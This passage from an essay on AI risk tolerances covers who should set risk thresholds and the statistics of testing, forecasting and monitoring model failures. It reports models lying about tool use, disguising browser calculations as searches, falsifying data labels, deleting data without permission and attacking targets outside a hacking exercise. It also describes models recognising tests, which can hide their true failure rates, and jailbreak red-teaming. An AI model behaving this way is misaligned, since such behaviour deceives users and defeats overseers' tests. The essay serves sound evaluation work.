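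A number can also distract people from the risk it represents. A team that has to keep its jailbreak rate below 1% on a fixed test can meet that limit by blocking only the attacks in the test. People who weigh all the evidence can respond to a warning sign that no test was designed to catch.

These are good reasons to distrust a single precise limit derived from a harm calculation for catastrophic misuse. They are weaker reasons to reject a tolerance, which is a decision about how much risk to accept. A parliament could decide that AI may add no more than one catastrophe per 10,000 years without knowing how many attackers there are. Checking whether a given model stays within that tolerance does require the science, which is often not yet good enough. Until it is, a regulator could set provisional limits on what testers can measure, such as hours of expert effort, and publish the range of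 risk that each limit might allow.

Poor evidence can also become an excuse for doing nothing. Cohere, for instance, left radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI out of its framework on the grounds that studies of their likelihood were immature. An unknown likelihood is a reason to keep a danger in the framework, study it and allow a wider margin.

### Who should decide

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West also want definite risk thresholds, but they object to AI companies and AI safety organisations setting them. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should only estimate the risk, and society should decide whether to accept it, because that decision depends on values as well as facts.

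Starr compares disabling one person for a year with disabling 365 people for a day each. The total number of days is the same, but many people would consider the first worse. An engineer can count the days but has no special authority to say how much worse it is. An AI developer faces the same kind of question when weighing the refusal of thousands of scientists against a small chance of an epidemic.

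For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths per million people per year, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life, and a design target far below that. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that elected representatives, regulators and experts set such thresholds together, even during the Cold War, and that competition with China does not justify skipping that process now.

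They also reject average human performance as a threshold for safety-critical systems, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This is a fair caution about using human error as a baseline. The specification for letter summaries only partly addresses it, by counting serious errors and omissions separately.

Developers have a practical argument for setting the limits themselves. They have the test results, understand the systems best and can change a standard within days. Legislation could take years, and the models it was written for might be obsolete by then. OpenAI proposes to build voluntary standards with other laboratories, with or without government support, and to seek international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

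This argument applies to the limits on particular safeguards, which need frequent revision. A tolerance can last much longer. The aviation figure that Ziosi and colleagues cite dates from 1988 and did not have to change with every new aircraft. The developers' conflict of interest also matters more for the tolerance, because a company that sets its own tolerance can loosen it when it would otherwise block a release.

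Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military systems and critical infrastructure, and their argument doesn't apply equally to every AI product. A hospital's board can reasonably set the tolerance for a summarising tool if patients have a say, because the hospital already answers to them for their care. The victims of an engineered epidemic might never have used the model or dealt with its developer. For that kind of risk, a legislature should set the tolerance, and a regulator could then divide it among the companies and turn it into limits that testers can check.

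## Testing whether a model meets its limit

A model that meets its limit can still fail the test, and one that exceeds its limit can pass. More trials make both mistakes rarer but never rule them out, so whoever writes the test has to decide how often each may happen.

### What a clean run proves

If a model has a failure rate p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. With a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 trials, that is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A clean run of 3,000 trials is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 0.1%. Statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound. When a test finds no failures, the bound is approximately

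upper bound = 3 / n

Even one or two failures raise the bound considerably, and with it the number of trials needed to support a given limit:

| Failures found | Upper bound | Trials for a limit of 0.1% | Trials for a limit of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 4,700 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 6,300 | 6.3 million |

These figures assume that the grader catches every failure. If it catches 90% of them, a run with no detected failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3.3 / n.

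The 5% risk applies to each test, so repeated testing raises the overall risk. A developer whose model has a true rate of 0.1% could run a fresh set of 3,000 trials whenever the last one produced a failure. Within ten attempts, it would have about a 40% chance of getting a run with no failures to show the regulator. The rules should therefore fix the number of trials in advance and require the developer to report every test, including the failed ones.

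### A rule for passing and failing

The hospital in the letter-summary example set a minimum level of 0.5% and a desirable level of 0.2%. It could pass any tool that makes no errors in 600 summaries, since 3 / 600 is 0.5%. A tool with a true rate of 0.5% would pass only 5% of the time, but a tool at the desirable level would pass only 30% of the time (0.998^600), so the hospital would probably reject it.

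Factories that inspect samples from a batch of goods have the same problem. They call the chance of accepting a bad batch the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. The hospital can keep the consumer's risk at 5% and reduce the producer's risk by testing more summaries and allowing some failures:

| Pass rule | Tool at 0.5% passes | Tool at 0.2% passes |
|---|---|---|
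| No failures in 600 summaries | 5% | 30% |
| At most 3 in 1,550 | 5% | 62% |
| At most 10 in 3,400 | 5% | 92% |

If a doctor needs five minutes to check a summary, the smallest test takes 50 hours and the largest about 280. The hospital has to decide whether lowering the risk of rejecting a good tool justifies the extra work.

Even in the largest test, a tool with a true rate of 0.4%, just within the limit, would pass only about 20% of the time. The hospital could use a more lenient rule and pass any tool whose measured rate is below 0.5%, but a tool with a true rate of exactly 0.5% would then pass nearly half the time. For invented allergies and doses, the supplier should have to prove that the tool meets the limit. A specification can make this choice explicit by stating both risks, for example "a tool at 0.5% has at most a 5% chance of passing, and a tool at 0.2% has at least a 90% chance".

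### When trials are not independent

Test writers often produce thousands of prompts by writing a hundred templates and changing the names, places or chemicals in each. If a model refuses one version of a template, it will probably refuse the others, so the thirtieth version reveals much less than the first.

Survey statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

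Here m is the number of trials per template, and ρ measures how similar the results within a template are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose a developer runs 3,000 prompts made from 100 templates with 30 versions each, and finds no failures:

| Similarity within a template (ρ) | Effective sample | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 769 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
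| 1 | 100 | 3% |

The developer cannot estimate ρ from a run with no failures, because all the results are the same. An older model that failed more often on the same templates can provide an estimate, although the new model may behave differently. Without such an estimate, the cautious choice is to treat the 100 templates as 100 trials.

Even slight similarity within groups matters when the groups are large. If the hospital's 3,400 letters come from 17 clinics with 200 letters each, a ρ of only 0.01 cuts the effective sample to about 1,140. Adding clinics helps more than adding letters from the same clinics. Likewise, sending one request 1,000 times gives a precise failure rate for that request but almost no information about other requests.

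### Forecasting failures too rare to count

For a popular model, even three million trials may be fewer than the queries it receives in a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extrapolate from a small test to a much larger number of queries. The method estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it receives that query. A query that has never produced the behaviour in testing may still have a one in 10,000 chance of doing so, and a count of zero failures leaves out this information.

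The method looks at how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries, n, increases. The researchers found that it roughly follows

−log(highest probability) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of success (10^−6), and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries will succeed about 0.2% of the time (10^−2.67) and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7% of the time (10^−1.78). An evaluator who sent each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

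The researchers tested the method on queries asking for instructions on dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes and models in their main misuse experiment, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 34% of forecasts were too low. A simpler statistical method gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

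An error of a factor of ten is large for a pass rule. If no query may succeed more than 1% of the time and the forecast is 0.5%, the true value could easily be 5%. Most of the experiments also measured the chance of one particular harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words. The method is therefore better for early warning than for certifying that a model meets its limit. If the forecast exceeds the limit, the developer has a reason to fix the model before anybody sees a failure.

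### Replaying real conversations

A developer that has already released a model can test the next one on requests from real users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes recent conversations from users who allow such use of their data, removes identifying details and the old model's last reply, and has the new model write another. An AI grader then counts the failures. After release, OpenAI repeats the count on real traffic and compares it with the forecast made before release.

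For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They improved the simulation after the model's release but fixed the forecasts before looking at the real results. Some of the rates, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Behaviour | Forecast | Observed | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 127 | 322 | 268 |
| Lying about the use of tools | 198 | 207 | 65 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 339 | 247 | 244 |
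| Disallowed content on violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The forecast for it was too low by a factor of about 21, the largest of the 20 errors. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering could reduce.

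On the main statistical measure, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one. But among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer than the old rate in eight. For lying about tools, for example, the old rate was a third of the new model's true rate.

A model whose forecast is below the limit can still exceed the limit in use. For fabricating facts, the closest of these behaviours to hallucination, GPT-5.4 had a forecast rate of 0.13% and an observed rate of 0.32%, so it would have passed a limit of 0.2% on its forecast and then exceeded it. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate, so a careful developer could require the forecast to be no more than a fifth of the limit. That margin would have covered the error on fabricated facts, but not the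 one on calculator hacking.

The number of conversations also limits what simulation can measure. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It suits hallucinations much better than requests for help with a biological weapon, which few users make.

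OpenAI ran a similar simulation before releasing GPT-6 Astra, using 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It reports that Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, a rate of 0.063%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks, a rate of 0.135%. Allowing for chance, the upper bound for Astra is about 0.08%. Neither model received a flag of the highest severity, which gives an upper bound of about one in 18,000 tasks. That rate would still be too high for an event that could cause a disaster, and the bound applies only to work like that of OpenAI's employees.

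Outside evaluators don't have a company's private conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues made forecasts from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. A regulator could use such a collection to check whether a developer's forecasts are plausible.

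### What a test against attackers can show

If a model resists all 3,000 jailbreaks in a test, the 0.1% upper bound on its failure rate applies only to further jailbreaks from the same source, not to those from an attacker with a new idea. The forecasting method of Jones, Tong and colleagues has the same restriction, because it assumes that attackers do not adapt to the model's replies.

Evaluators can partly allow for this by including attacks that the developer has not trained the model to resist. OpenAI took half the prompts in Astra's fixed set of jailbreaks from an attacking model that had not been used to produce training data. This is a fairer test than reusing the training attacks, but the prompts still come from only two sources.

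For a determined attacker, it makes more sense to count the teams that try to break the model than the prompts they send. Four private companies tested Astra's safeguards, and none found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. When n is small, the upper bound after no successes is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

None of the four teams succeeded, which puts the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate at 53%. Even if the four were a random sample of expert teams, the result would be compatible with about half of all such teams succeeding. The companies had unusually good access, including information about which safeguard had blocked each attempt, so their failure is more reassuring than that of four ordinary teams, but it does not show that jailbreaks are rare.

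The same arithmetic gives a pass rule for the limit suggested earlier, that no more than half of expert teams find a universal jailbreak within four hours. The model passes if five teams try and all fail, because if half of all teams could break it, five teams would all fail only 3% of the time. A rule that allows one success needs eight teams. A limit of one team in ten would need 29 teams with no successes. Teams that share methods also count as a cluster, so five teams from one company may provide little more evidence than one team.

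When a test searches for ways to make a model fail, its conclusion has to state how much effort went into the search, as in "five independent teams with these skills and tools each tried for four hours in November and found nothing". OpenAI gives some of this information for its own automated attacks on Astra. One part of the search used about 200,000 GPU-hours, and the attackers could see the model's private reasoning. The searches found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then worked to block. Blocking them changes the product, so only a further search can show how well the new version resists attack.

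### Models that recognise tests

Measured failure rates can be too low because models often recognise tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It classified as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from each of six groups of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Formatting such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py" made many of the tests recognisable.

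Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted, and neither proves that the model behaves differently. A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. If a model never fails when it recognises a test, and fails at its normal rate otherwise, then

true rate = measured rate / (1 − share of tests recognised)

If a model never fails the tests it recognises, its measured failure rate understates its true rate. With a measured rate of 0.1%, the true rate is 0.2% if the model recognises half the tests, and 10% if it recognises 99% of them.

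Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran into this difficulty with Astra. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained what harm inaccurate data would do, and the model never falsified labels. Counting only sampling error, the upper bound on the failure rate with those instructions is 0.015%. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model was set to reason. Apollo, which had only three days for the work, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere. Apollo was right, because more runs of a recognisable test would lower the upper bound without making the test more realistic.

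OpenAI has some evidence that Astra's improvement in the simulated coding tasks was not explained by the model recognising that it was being tested. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of those tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned it, Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer over all the tasks. However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and this check would miss those cases. Astra is also much better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning. In passages of similar length, it followed instructions about how to reason 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

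A model's recognition that it is being tested can also make its measured failure rate too high. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), the model took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. It often considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute could not tell how much this influenced its actions. A model that attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake is less dangerous than one that attacks real targets in 12% of runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500, so a test's wording can affect the result more than the number of runs does.

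### Monitoring after release

Laboratories keep checking an analyser after it passes its first test, because it may not stay accurate. *Behind the scenes of EQA* (Buchta, Marrington and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of checking. Laboratories use internal quality control continuously to decide whether today's results are reliable enough to release. External quality assessment (EQA) comes afterwards and uses samples from an outside agency. The first published surveys, from the late 1940s and early 1950s, found that laboratories' results for the same sample differed by a factor of two to four, even for solutions of a pure substance.

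For internal control, a laboratory typically measures a sample with a known value every day and holds back patients' results if the reading is too far from that value. An AI developer can do the same by sending a set of test prompts through the finished product every day, with all its safeguards on. Suppose the product normally fails on 4 of 2,000 daily prompts. If the alarm is set at 11 or more failures, chance alone will trigger it about once a year. If the true failure rate rises from 0.2% to 0.5%, the alarm will go off within two or three days on average.

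External checks matter because a company may overlook its own faults or hide them. Most of the countries that Buchta and colleagues list legally require laboratories to take part in external schemes, and in six, including Germany and the United States, a laboratory that performs poorly can lose money or its permission to do the test. External tests of AI models should be blind, so that neither the model nor the developer can pick out the test prompts. A regulator could send these prompts from ordinary accounts and word them like real users' messages.

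Laboratories compare each new batch of reagent with an earlier one, and developers can do the same with versions of a model. They give the old and new versions the same prompts and look at those that only one version fails. Suppose that, of 10,000 prompts, both versions pass on 9,960, both fail on 12, only the new version fails on 20, and only the old version fails on 8. If the versions were equally good, a split this unfavourable to the new one would occur less than 2% of the time. The developer has good reason to hold back the update, although the failure rate has risen only from 0.20% to 0.32%.

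Developers should repeat the comparison whenever they change the model's standing instructions, the safety classifiers or the tools the model can use, as well as when they introduce a new version of the model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Changes to the standing instructions may explain part of this variation.

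Live monitoring can catch failures that no test prompt provokes. OpenAI runs a second system that monitors Astra's reasoning and actions during tool use and can pause a conversation if it detects serious misbehaviour. The monitor runs alongside the model and doesn't approve each step, so harm can occur before it reacts. It may also miss failures, so the number of alarms is a minimum count of failures and cannot show that a model is within its limit.

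### When to withdraw a model or change its limit

It is best to agree on the triggers before release, when nobody yet has customers to lose. For the hospital's summarising tool and a public chatbot, they might be:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| At least 20 failures in a monthly check of 2,000 summaries | Suspend the tool and find the cause |
| One confirmed failure of the highest severity | Suspend the affected function at once |
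| A universal jailbreak still works after the agreed repair time | Withdraw public access to the dangerous capability |
| Doctors miss more planted errors than before | Recalculate the limit |
| A new version is much more capable of causing harm | Recalculate the limit before release |

The first trigger allows for chance. A tool exactly at the 0.5% limit would average 10 failures in 2,000 summaries, and would have only about a 4% chance of reaching 20 in at least one month of the year. But the trigger is slow to respond, because a tool whose true rate has doubled to 1% would set it off in only about half of the monthly checks. A hospital can accept that delay if it investigates smaller increases in the meantime. For help with weapons or attacks on infrastructure, a single severe failure should be enough to set off the trigger, because a disaster could happen before there is statistical proof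 that the rate is too high.

The limit should change only when the facts behind it change, so a failed test is not a reason to loosen it. If a new trial with planted errors shows that the hospital's doctors now miss 60% of false statements instead of 40%, its limit falls from 0.5% to about 0.33%. The hospital would then have to improve or stop using a tool with a failure rate of 0.4%, even though that rate has not changed since the hospital bought it.
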